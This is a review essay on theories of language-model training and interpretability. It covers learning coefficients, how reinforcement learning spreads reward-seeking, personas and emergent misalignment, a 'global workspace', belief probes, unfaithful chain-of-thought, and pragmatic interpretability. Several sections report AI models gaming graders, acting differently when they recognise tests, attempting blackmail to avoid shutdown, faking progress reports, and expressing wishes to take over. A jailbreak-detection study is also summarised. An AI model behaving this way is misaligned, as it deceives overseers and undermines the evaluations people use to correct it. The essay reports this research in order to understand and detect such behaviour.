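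In an ordinary statistical model, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of parameters. In the two-weight network, λ is ½ instead of 1 because the weights can change without raising the loss as long as their product stays right. The learning coefficient is therefore a better guide to a network's complexity than the number of weights.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen and colleagues tested the theory on the toy models of superposition that Elhage and colleagues introduced. They calculated the coefficients for a network with 18 adjustable numbers that stores six features in two dimensions. The network can arrange all six features as a hexagon, or leave one out and arrange the other five as a pentagon.

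| Arrangement | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Variant of the pentagon | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The hexagon's coefficient is 1.5 higher than the pentagon's because the hexagon fixes three more numbers, two for the direction of the sixth feature and one for its constant. With 100 examples, the formula gives a free energy of about 39 for the pentagon and 44 for the hexagon, so the learner should settle on the pentagon. With 1,000, the figures are 117 and 107, so it should settle on the hexagon. The two free energies are equal at about 450 examples, though the smaller terms the formula omits could change that number. The learner should never settle on the variant, because it is as complex as the hexagon and fits worse.

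The theory would have failed its test if a Bayesian learner had kept to the pentagon long after the predicted switch. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary training also went from simple arrangements with a high loss to more complex ones with a low loss, but this is a weaker test because the formula describes Bayesian learning, not ordinary training. Furman and Lau (2024) write in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that Bayesian learning is the best understood method for models of this kind. Gradient descent follows a single path through the weights and might never reach the region that a Bayesian learner would favour.

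### Finding stages in a language model's training

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) explains that each kind of model generally needs its own mathematical analysis, and even for three-layer networks it derives only an upper bound.

Researchers instead estimate the coefficient with a method that Lau and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. They start at the trained weights and move them repeatedly, using random nudges to push them away and the slope of the loss to pull them back. If the loss rises little on average, the valley is roomy and λ is small. For example, suppose a model has one weight, w, and the pull has strength 30, so that each value of w turns up with probability proportional to exp(−30 × loss). With a loss of w², the average loss is 1/60, and multiplying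 by 30 gives ½. With a loss of w⁴, the average is 1/120, which gives ¼. These are the exact values of λ. Furman and Lau got accurate estimates for networks with up to 100 million weights, but these were linear networks, for which the correct values were known.

Hoogland and colleagues applied the method to a small language model in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). The model had two attention layers and about three million weights. They estimated λ throughout training, used the shape of the resulting curve to divide training into stages, and then looked at what the model had learned in each. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists the five stages they found:

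1. The model learns common pairs of tokens.
2. It learns longer patterns, including some with gaps, such as "neither" followed later by "nor".
3. Some attention heads begin to look at the token just before the current one.
4. Induction heads begin to form. These look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again.
5. The model changes in some other way that the researchers could not identify.

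The third and fourth stages are the most interesting because the two parts of a known circuit develop in them. The heads that form in the third stage mark each token with the one before it, and the induction heads that form in the fourth rely on them. The learning coefficient identified both stages, although the method was not set up to look for attention heads.

But the theory didn't predict that the model would form induction heads. It suggested that the complexity of the solution would change when the model's structure did. The researchers had to use other methods to find out what had changed, and in the fifth stage they couldn't. A model also has many properties to measure, so some of them would probably change during any stage. The evidence would be more convincing if someone took the curve from a new training run, wrote down when a particular circuit should form, and only then looked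 inside the model.

Model complexity typically rises from one stage to the next, but not always, according to *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads*. A fall in complexity doesn't contradict the free-energy formula, which favors a solution that is both simpler and more accurate. It would be worse for the theory if a major circuit formed and λ, accurately measured, stayed the same.

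### Which traits reinforcement learning spreads

Some theories describe which habits become more common during reinforcement learning, without reference to the model's weights. The habit that worries researchers most is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high score from its grader instead of simply doing the task. A reward-seeking model may do well in training and then behave badly where it expects no grader.

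*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, offers a simple mathematical model of how this habit could spread. It resembles the equations biologists use for competing species. If p is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, then in the simplest case

rate of change of p is proportional to p(1 − p) × (success rate with reward-seeking − success rate without it)

A rare habit spreads slowly even if it helps. For the same difference in success rates, the habit's frequency p grows 25 times faster when it is 50% than when it is 1%. While reward-seeking is rare, training mostly exercises the model's ordinary skills for the task, and these may become as effective as reward-seeking before it has spread.

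Varied training changes this. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts in a single environment, meaning one kind of task with its own grader. A trick that works only there can be practiced on every attempt. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can be practiced on only ten, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards could be useful in every environment. The essay therefore predicted that more diverse training would make reward-seeking more likely. In its simulations, the rarer the habit was at the start, the more environments were needed for it to become dominant, and the relationship was nearly a straight line with both plotted on logarithmic scales.

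The prediction holds only if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so varied training might simply spread useful general skills. The essay lists several of its own unrealistic assumptions, including that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, and that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a reward-seeker do it.

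In December, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced a fuller theory, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that if total computation stays the same, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested their framework on several training pipelines and on language models of different sizes.

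To test the prediction about variety, researchers have to train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, using the same amount of computation for each. This is a separate task from showing that the framework accounts for how traits changed in particular runs. The prediction would be wrong if reward-seeking had an advantage and carried over well but was no more common in the copy with more varied training. *Physics of RL* recommends running this test on models built for the purpose, in which researchers can measure or even set the advantage and the carry-over. It considers analyzing existing training runs hopelessly difficult, because too many things vary at once.

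Evidence from existing runs is mixed. In July, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and some other authority, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same thing on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This doesn't refute the theory, since the two models may have differed in how varied their training was and in how often they sought reward to begin with. But the change in o3 isn't enough to show that every model trained by reinforcement learning becomes a reward-seeker.

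### From small networks to large ones

The obvious objection to these theories is that their clearest successes come from tiny networks or invented data. Chen's network had 18 adjustable numbers, and Shai's transformer read the output of a machine with three states. Hoogland's model learned from real text, but Llama-3-8B has more than 2,000 times as many weights, and the leading commercial models are even larger. A big model may have structures that small models are too small to contain. It also goes through several kinds of training, with different data and goals, whereas each theory deals with one kind at a time.

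Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases but to work better for realistic networks. They think size makes networks easier to explain, much as the huge number of molecules in a gas makes its pressure very predictable. A sum of independent random contributions has a relative variation of about 10% with 100 contributions and 0.1% with a million. The neurons of a trained network aren't independent, so the comparison is only suggestive, but physicists have learned to deal with interacting particles too.

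Proponents of a general theory can also point to results from small models that carry over to large ones. Engineers can't afford to try many different step sizes on a huge model. Theorists worked out how settings such as the step size should change as a network gets wider, so engineers can now find good settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one. Companies also use scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of training, to help decide how to spend their computing budget before they train the model.

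A model of any size that predicts a process perfectly has to distinguish between histories that lead to different futures, so the argument for belief states doesn't depend on size. But real models are not perfect predictors, and the argument doesn't establish what form the information will take. The fractal in a small transformer is evidence about that form, but larger models might not represent the information in the same way.

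The successes with large models so far mostly concern totals and averages, such as the loss. Simon and colleagues accept this limit and say that a theory that described everything would be as useless as a map the size of the world. They hope learning mechanics will give interpretability researchers firmer foundations for studying the details. For some purposes, the details matter most. For example, a neuron that makes a model write insecure code when the input contains a certain password has almost no effect on the average loss, so a scaling law could fit that model as well as it fits a harmless one.

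## Personas, simulators and beliefs as theories or metaphors

People often describe language models in terms borrowed from minds, theatre and animals, such as a simulator of characters, a role-player, a stochastic parrot, a mask over something alien, or a holder of beliefs. These descriptions are much easier to grasp than a learning coefficient, but it is harder to tell whether they explain anything.

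McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers about giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", a common practice at the time. In a passage reproduced in *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), he says that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question, and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott says the researcher should instead call it "G0034" and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 does some part of understanding.

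Researchers still name parts of programs after mental processes. "Attention" in a transformer is a weighted average, and the code would compute the same thing if it were named G0034. *A Comment on Noah Smith's "The Moderately Easy Problem of Consciousness"* (2026) accuses some computer scientists of forgetting that their metaphors are metaphors, and of treating "attention is all you need", the title of the paper that introduced the transformer, as a metaphysical claim.

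McDermott's advice suggests testing any borrowed description by replacing the borrowed word with "G0034" and seeing what is left. If the description is a theory, it still rules out some observations, so it could turn out to be wrong. It also specifies what to measure, so that two researchers could agree on whether a model has G0034. If G0034 is supposed to explain behaviour, changing it should change the behaviour in the predicted way, as replacing Texas with California changed "Austin" to "Sacramento".

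A description that fails this test can still help researchers form hypotheses, because people know far more about characters and brains than about lists of 4,096 numbers. For example, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) drew on clinical psychology to write passages that convey emotion without emotional keywords. These passages showed that detecting emotion in a text and identifying which emotion it is are separable in language models, a distinction that standard tests had missed. McDermott's warning applies only when somebody treats the name as evidence.

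### What a parrot could not do

Emily Bender and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a system that strings pieces of language together by probability, without reference to meaning. Read strictly, the phrase implies that a model can only repeat or lightly rearrange its training text, so it should fail on problems whose answers are not in that text.

Keller and Eisenmann review experiments that bear on this. In a false-belief task, someone puts an object in one place, it ends up somewhere else while they are away, and the test-taker has to say where they will look for it. GPT-4 did as well as people on published tasks, but it had probably seen them in training. In a later study, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

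Other results look more like parroting. In one standard task, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person would expect chocolate. But another group found that many such errors disappeared when the prompt stated that people can see what is in a transparent bag. The errors may therefore have come more from missing what transparency implies than from trouble reasoning about beliefs.

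The strict parrot theory is therefore testable, and it is false as a general account, though models make some of the mistakes it predicts. People often retreat to a looser version, which says that a model "only recombines patterns". That version rules out nothing, because anyone can call a correct answer a recombined pattern.

### The Assistant as a character

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators, and in 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as role-playing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops these ideas into a more definite theory.

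A language model first learns to predict text from books, news articles and web forums. To continue a story in which David wants the same job as Linda, it has to represent what each of them wants and knows. Developers then turn the model into a chatbot by having it continue a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant. According to the persona selection model, further training mainly refines which character the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues therefore think it is sensible to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and goals, just as we can discuss what Hamlet wants without thinking that the play wants anything. They think it is much more doubtful to talk about the beliefs and goals of the underlying model.

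Calling a model a simulator rules out very little, because a good simulator could produce almost any character. The persona selection model adds the claim that training a model to give a certain reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

This would explain a strange result called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to answer simple coding requests with insecure code, and the models then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. The training examples had no obvious connection with those desires, but a person who slips security holes into someone else's code is more likely than most people to be malicious. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

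Such explanations are easy to make up afterwards, so an experiment that separates the character from the code is more informative. Researchers trained models on the same insecure code but changed the users' prompts to ask for it, and the models did not become broadly misaligned. If learning to write bad code were enough to cause broad misalignment, both versions of the training should have caused it. The persona selection model rules it out in the second version, because writing insecure code on request is no sign of malice and so should not make the Assistant malicious. However, Marks and colleagues wrote after these results were known.

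*The Assistant Axis* (2026) also looked for characters inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers drew up 275 roles, including an editor and a jester, and wrote five sets of instructions to elicit each one. They prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. They then computed a direction in the models' activations for each role.

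The ordinary Assistant lay at one end of an axis, near helpful professionals. When the researchers pushed activations towards the other end, the models seemed to stop identifying as AIs. Marks and colleagues report that the same axis exists in versions of the models from before Assistant training, where it appears to represent helpful human characters.

Miles Wang and colleagues found something similar in versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this feature made misaligned behaviour more common, and weakening it had the opposite effect. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes other patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. For traits like these, "persona" is no longer just a metaphor, because it names a pattern of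 activity that researchers can measure and use to change the Assistant's behaviour.

*Whether, Not Which* supports a weaker part of the theory. Its probes for emotion worked as well on models without Assistant training as on models with it, so the information about emotion was there before that training, whether or not the models used it.

Mistakes that no human character would make are harder to explain with the persona selection model. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that the statement was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was true. Marks and colleagues reply that an author can write a character badly. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have got it wrong. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If human-like behaviour counts as evidence for a persona and inhuman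 behaviour counts as bad writing, no behaviour could count against the theory.

Marks and colleagues also warn that features inherited from the first stage of training may be easier to interpret than features learned later. Researchers would then find too much evidence for personas, because they would be more likely to miss the features learned later.

The model behind a persona might also have aims of its own. A popular cartoon shows the model as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, that plays the Assistant for inscrutable reasons. On the opposing view, the model is more like an operating system, which runs the Assistant and has no aims. Ordinary conversations can't settle this, because a shoggoth that played the Assistant well enough would behave just like it. The shoggoth remains a metaphor until somebody says what to look for inside the model. Researchers could, for example,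 search across the 275 roles for a goal that keeps affecting behaviour whichever character the model plays. Finding one would be evidence against the operating system view. Marks and colleagues leave open which view is right.

### A workspace borrowed from neuroscience

According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised processes outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 have something that works similarly. Their claim is about access consciousness, meaning that information is available for report, reasoning and the control of behaviour. They take no position on whether models experience anything.

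They find the workspace with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the stream at the last layer:

J = average of (change in the final stream at position t′) / (small change in the layer's stream at position t)

J is a square table of average slopes, with one row and one column for each number in the stream. The average covers 1,000 prompts and all pairs of positions where t′ is at or after t. Suppose raising one number by 0.01 raises a number in the final stream by 0.03 in one context and by 0.01 in another. The slopes are 3 and 1, so if these were the only contexts, the entry in J would be 2. Averaging reduces effects that depend on one context.

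To read a stream h from that layer, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last step, in which W is the table that turns the stream into token scores:

lens(h) = softmax(W × rescaled(Jh))

This ranks the tokens that h tends to make the model output, immediately or later. Each token also gets its own direction in the layer's stream. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for everything that can be built by adding a few of these directions, usually at most 25.

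When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though that word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the stream's spider component for its ant component, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5.

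Swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping "8" for "6" directly, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the ant direction just happened to contain a bit of "6", both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

Some directions in the model hold intermediate results, as in the Dallas example. If that were all we meant, we could call them "G0034" instead of a "workspace". The borrowed word "workspace" also implies that many parts of the model can read the same directions, and that routine processing doesn't need them.

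Gurnee and colleagues tested this sharing by swapping France for another country, such as China, in questions about its capital, language and continent. They did the same with months, animals and numbers, using 16 kinds of question in all. The swap produced the correct answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. This is mixed support, but the lens may be at fault, because most failures involved concepts it had picked up only weakly.

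The evidence about routine processing is better. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. The model then identified the passage's language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages. If the swap had altered every representation of the passage's language in the model, the continuation should have changed too.

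The J-space is also a small part of what the model represents. On another set of 90 two-step prompts, it accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variation in the researchers' separate measure of the intermediate concept. Swapping only this part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping all the rest. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers kept the concept's J-space part fixed.

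The account also led to the prediction that, if a model reasons silently with things it might say, training it on what it would say if interrupted should change what it does when nobody interrupts. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to. They then showed it records of agents that had failed to find a software bug and faked one, and asked for a progress report without asking it to reflect. The training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the fake as real. Removing the J-space directions for words such as "honest" raised the score back to 0.22. On a second test of deception, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

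### What the word "workspace" adds

Erik Hoel, a consciousness researcher, argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* that the workspace claim is close to trivial. He reasons that the lens picks out whatever the model is disposed to output, so the model should be expected to be able to report it. He adds that if a theory equates consciousness with being reportable, no report could contradict the theory. Hoel also points out that the paper shows a sharp division into early, middle and late layers only for Sonnet 4.5, and that an outside analysis of open models didn't find one.

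Hoel is right that the link with reporting comes from the method, and Gurnee and colleagues say that some relationship is expected by construction. But the method did not guarantee that the French swap would change the author and leave the Spanish prose unchanged. A commenter on Hoel's essay argues that any network that chains several steps efficiently will reuse its intermediate results. If so, the experiments are sound, but "workspace" is only a name for this reuse.

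Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, whose group explained the addition network, to write *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. Nanda is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but offers no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace. Nanda has also replicated the core findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports less success with a much older and smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied large commercial models and don't know how the J-space depends on size.

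The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of the theory, are more enthusiastic. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark but also list what is missing. The brain keeps a thought active through loops of connections, whereas a transformer passes information forward through its layers and can loop only by reading its own output. Their theory also predicts dedicated workspace neurons, but the J-space shares its neurons with everything else.

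In an early draft of their commentary, they also noted that nobody had shown ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of a stimulus into awareness. Anthropic's researchers then added an experiment that blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the model, they stayed close to those for one country or the other, and switched abruptly between the two as the proportions changed. On Hoel's deflationary reading, the model has simply committed to an interpretation, which it would have to do at some point anyway.

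Even so, the comparison with the brain was a useful metaphor because it gave people a reason to run this experiment. "Workspace" becomes a theory when it means a small set of directions that many parts of a model read, and that are necessary for flexible reasoning but not for routine text prediction. The word is still a metaphor when someone uses it to suggest brain-like loops or conscious experience.

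### Does a model believe what it represents?

In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers argued for propositional interpretability, or explaining an AI system in terms of attitudes such as believing or wanting something to be true. Those who pursue this usually look for the attitudes inside the model. Two of them, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, give the practical reason that we have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but perfect access to the models' insides.

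Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that looking inside a model is not enough. They begin with Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for counting an internal state as a belief: it should usually be true, fit with the system's other beliefs, work the same way across topics, and guide what the system does.

An early probe for truth did not meet these conditions. It failed when other researchers tested it on sentences containing "not", so it had not found a general representation of truth. Later probes have done better. Lennart Bürger's group found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative.

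A probe can only detect properties its designers thought to label. When researchers probed a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, the results depended heavily on whether they labelled the squares "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours". A probe for truth might likewise be detecting what experts widely believe, since truth and expert belief would give the same labels on most test sentences.

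Friedman and Duede's main objection is that the four conditions do not distinguish belief from acceptance. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. The accepted claim still guides what the lawyer says in court and has to fit with the rest of the case. We could tell the two apart by varying the evidence and the stakes, since a belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across settings, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede find it hard to see how a probe could show this difference, so they want researchers to combine internal tools with severe tests of behaviour in many contexts.

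Gurnee and colleagues used an internal method, the lens, to study Sonnet 4.5 in a version of the test in which a model can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. In 71% of runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

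The intervention shows that something inside the model represented the scenario as artificial and helped to prevent blackmail. This may not mean the model believed it was being tested. It might have been treating the story as fiction only for the purpose of answering, as the lawyer assumes a client's innocence for the purpose of arguing the case. Researchers could test this by adding evidence that the emails are real, raising the stakes, and checking whether activations along the same directions change together with the behaviour.

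Friedman and Duede seem right that such tests are necessary, since Goyal's lie detectors had full access to the models but still did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. Behaviour alone is also weak evidence, because a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. "Belief" stops being a metaphor when an internal state responds to evidence, holds steady across settings, and changes behaviour when researchers alter it. No experiment described here has shown all three for a single state.

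### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that nobody should treat this reasoning as an explanation without checking, even though it looks like the most direct one we could ask for.

Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12. It writes that the third side is 13 and the total is 30. If the written steps explain the answer, changing 13 to 14 and letting the model continue should give 31. If the model still gives 30, it got the answer some other way. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case in which a model wrote that the third side was 16, which would make the total 33, but later added 13 without mentioning the change.

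Some written reasoning leaves out what decided the answer. When researchers added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question, models usually chose C and gave reasons for it, even where they would often have chosen differently without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one case, a model given the hint that the answer was 4 invented intermediate arithmetic that led to 4. Barez and colleagues note that such tests may overstate the problem, because a model that doesn't mention a hint can still report other parts of its reasoning accurately.

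Reasoning that a model writes before an answer also differs from an explanation it gives afterwards in that the reasoning can affect the answer, because the model reads its own earlier words as it writes. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up the approximate sum of two numbers of that size. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying digits, but this explanation came too late to affect the answer.

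The workspace experiments suggest that models do rely on the steps they write out. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active J-space directions, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. They think the model used the written text to store results it would otherwise have had to keep in the J-space. So written steps can be part of how a model reaches its answer, even when they leave out other parts of the process.

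People often treat a model's written reasoning as an account of what the model was really doing. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and 21.7% relied on the reasoning in this way. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did. These figures are rough, since GPT-4o saw only excerpts, but the medical examples are worrying. A doctor might accept a diagnosis because the written reasoning is sensible, when the model had relied on an irrelevant feature of the patient's record.

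Barez and colleagues recommend keeping written reasoning for communication and monitoring, and testing it before relying on it as an explanation. Editing the steps shows whether the answer depends on them. Finding a cause that the text never mentions, such as a hint, requires changing the prompt or looking inside the model. Even reasoning that passed every such test would explain the answer only at the level of its written steps. In the triangle problem, we would learn that the model added 25 and 144 to get 169, but not how it did the addition.

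## The case for partial understanding

A model's features, circuits and written reasoning each explain only part of what it does. For years, many researchers in mechanistic interpretability hoped that better methods would explain nearly everything. Some now think this was the wrong goal and would judge a method by the problems it solves, even if most of the model stays unexplained. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved toward this view.

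### Why DeepMind stopped aiming for a full account

In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Its own progress and that of others had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few features, still made large errors. Bigger autoencoders picked up concepts that smaller ones had missed, so the smaller ones' errors had contained real information about the model. Experiments that disabled part of a model were hard to interpret because other parts often compensated.

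Models have also become harder to study. They now reason at length, use other programs and act over many steps, and most existing techniques work poorly on this behavior. But models have started to do things worth investigating, such as detecting when somebody is testing them. The team thinks that artificial general intelligence might arrive within two to five years, so it prefers work that will be useful soon.

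Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had said much the same in July 2025. In a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He sees no realistic way to understand enough of the mess inside one to give the robust guarantees some people want.

The team now starts with a long-term aim and looks for a task on today's models that would show progress towards it. For example, if the aim is to find hidden goals in future models, one researcher can train a model to have a particular goal, and others who haven't been told the goal can try to discover it. The team tries simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and uses more complicated ones only when these fail.

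DeepMind's team also wants researchers to test their explanations with predictions that don't rely on interpretability's own concepts. For example, a researcher might claim that a feature represents awareness of being tested, and list passages where it is active. It would be better evidence if changing the model's activations along a direction made from test-related prompts changed how often the model attempted blackmail. The team would hold ambitious reverse-engineering to the same standard, but doesn't want it to stop.

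The team adopted this standard partly because it regretted its earlier approach. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately they reproduced activations at a given level of sparsity. But nobody knew how accurate they had to be before they were useful. The team says it learned far more once it applied the autoencoders to a task.

### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

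Users with harmful intentions often disguise their requests with jailbreaks, for example by telling the model to play a character who follows no rules. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind wanted a detector that could identify these users even when their jailbreaks were unlike any in its training examples. They expected autoencoders to help, since a detector that could use only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in those examples.

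They built two kinds of detector for Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. The first was an ordinary linear probe. It took the list of numbers x in the residual stream at layer 20 and computed

score = w · x + b

where training on labelled prompts set the weights w and the constant b. The second kind used the autoencoder's features z instead of x, and gave a non-zero weight to only k of them.

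The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, some with jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. To make the task harder, they included prompts that contained a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in the request.

The linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't separate even the training examples. A detector using about 20 features worked on the training examples and on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

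They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations. This lowered the score by only about 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones, which is about one extra mistake in every twenty pairs of prompts. The copy had lost information that hardly mattered for the familiar prompts but did matter for the unfamiliar ones, so testing it only on familiar prompts would have made it look nearly perfect.

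It isn't clear why the features did so badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have struggled. Or this autoencoder may have learned the wrong features. Smith and colleagues think both probably played a part.

The autoencoder did help reveal a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless training prompts had included questions, and one of the features that best separated the two kinds of prompt turned out to respond to question marks. The researchers fixed this before comparing the detectors, which presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the autoencoder. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such flaws about as well, and that adding autoencoder features to a set of ordinary detectors gave no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways from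 our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers say that promising results repeatedly misled them, and that the advantage disappeared whenever they looked hard for a good simple method to compare against.

Autoencoders have also done poorly at steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its output towards some concept. In AxBench (2025), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared steering methods on two Gemma 2 models, with another language model grading the results. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Smith and colleagues cite this comparison, along with poor results on making models forget information, among their reasons for giving autoencoder research a lower priority.

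In all of these tasks, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and could collect examples of it. DeepMind's team still finds autoencoders useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for. In one project, researchers studying why models make up facts came across features that seemed to be active only on names the model had learned facts about. Changing these features could make the model give a made-up answer instead of "I don't know", or the reverse.

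### A model that passed every test

DeepMind's favourite example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misbehaviour, and the rate had dropped to 0%. But Sonnet 4.5 was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one, so the result did not necessarily mean that the model was very well behaved.

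A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic made the model less aware that it was being tested. They used a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In outline, if x₁ is the model's activations on a prompt that suggests a test and x₂ is its activations on one that doesn't, then

v = x₁ − x₂, and during the test x becomes x − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. With v subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers had also tried sparse autoencoder features, which did no better than this simple subtraction. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses the case to argue for trying simple methods first.

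Behavioural testing alone had given the wrong impression here, and that impression would have been difficult to correct with more behavioural tests. Models can often recognise text that another model wrote, which rules out using a model to write more realistic tests cheaply. Telling the model that it isn't being tested might make it more likely to treat the prompt as a test. Steering let the researchers keep every prompt the same and change only how the model responded to signs of a test.

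The 8% figure is not a good estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes in a footnote that the direction might also have contained something related to misconduct, in which case subtracting it could have directly caused the bad behaviour. The team doubts that this happened, but researchers have to check, for example by subtracting unrelated directions of the same size and seeing whether misbehaviour rises as much. The result also depended on which direction the researchers chose, because several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it attempt blackmail.

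The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that nobody should have taken the 0% at face value. The workspace researchers' blackmail experiment on the same model also supports it, using a different method. Neither group had to explain how the model recognises a test.

### Problems solved from the outside

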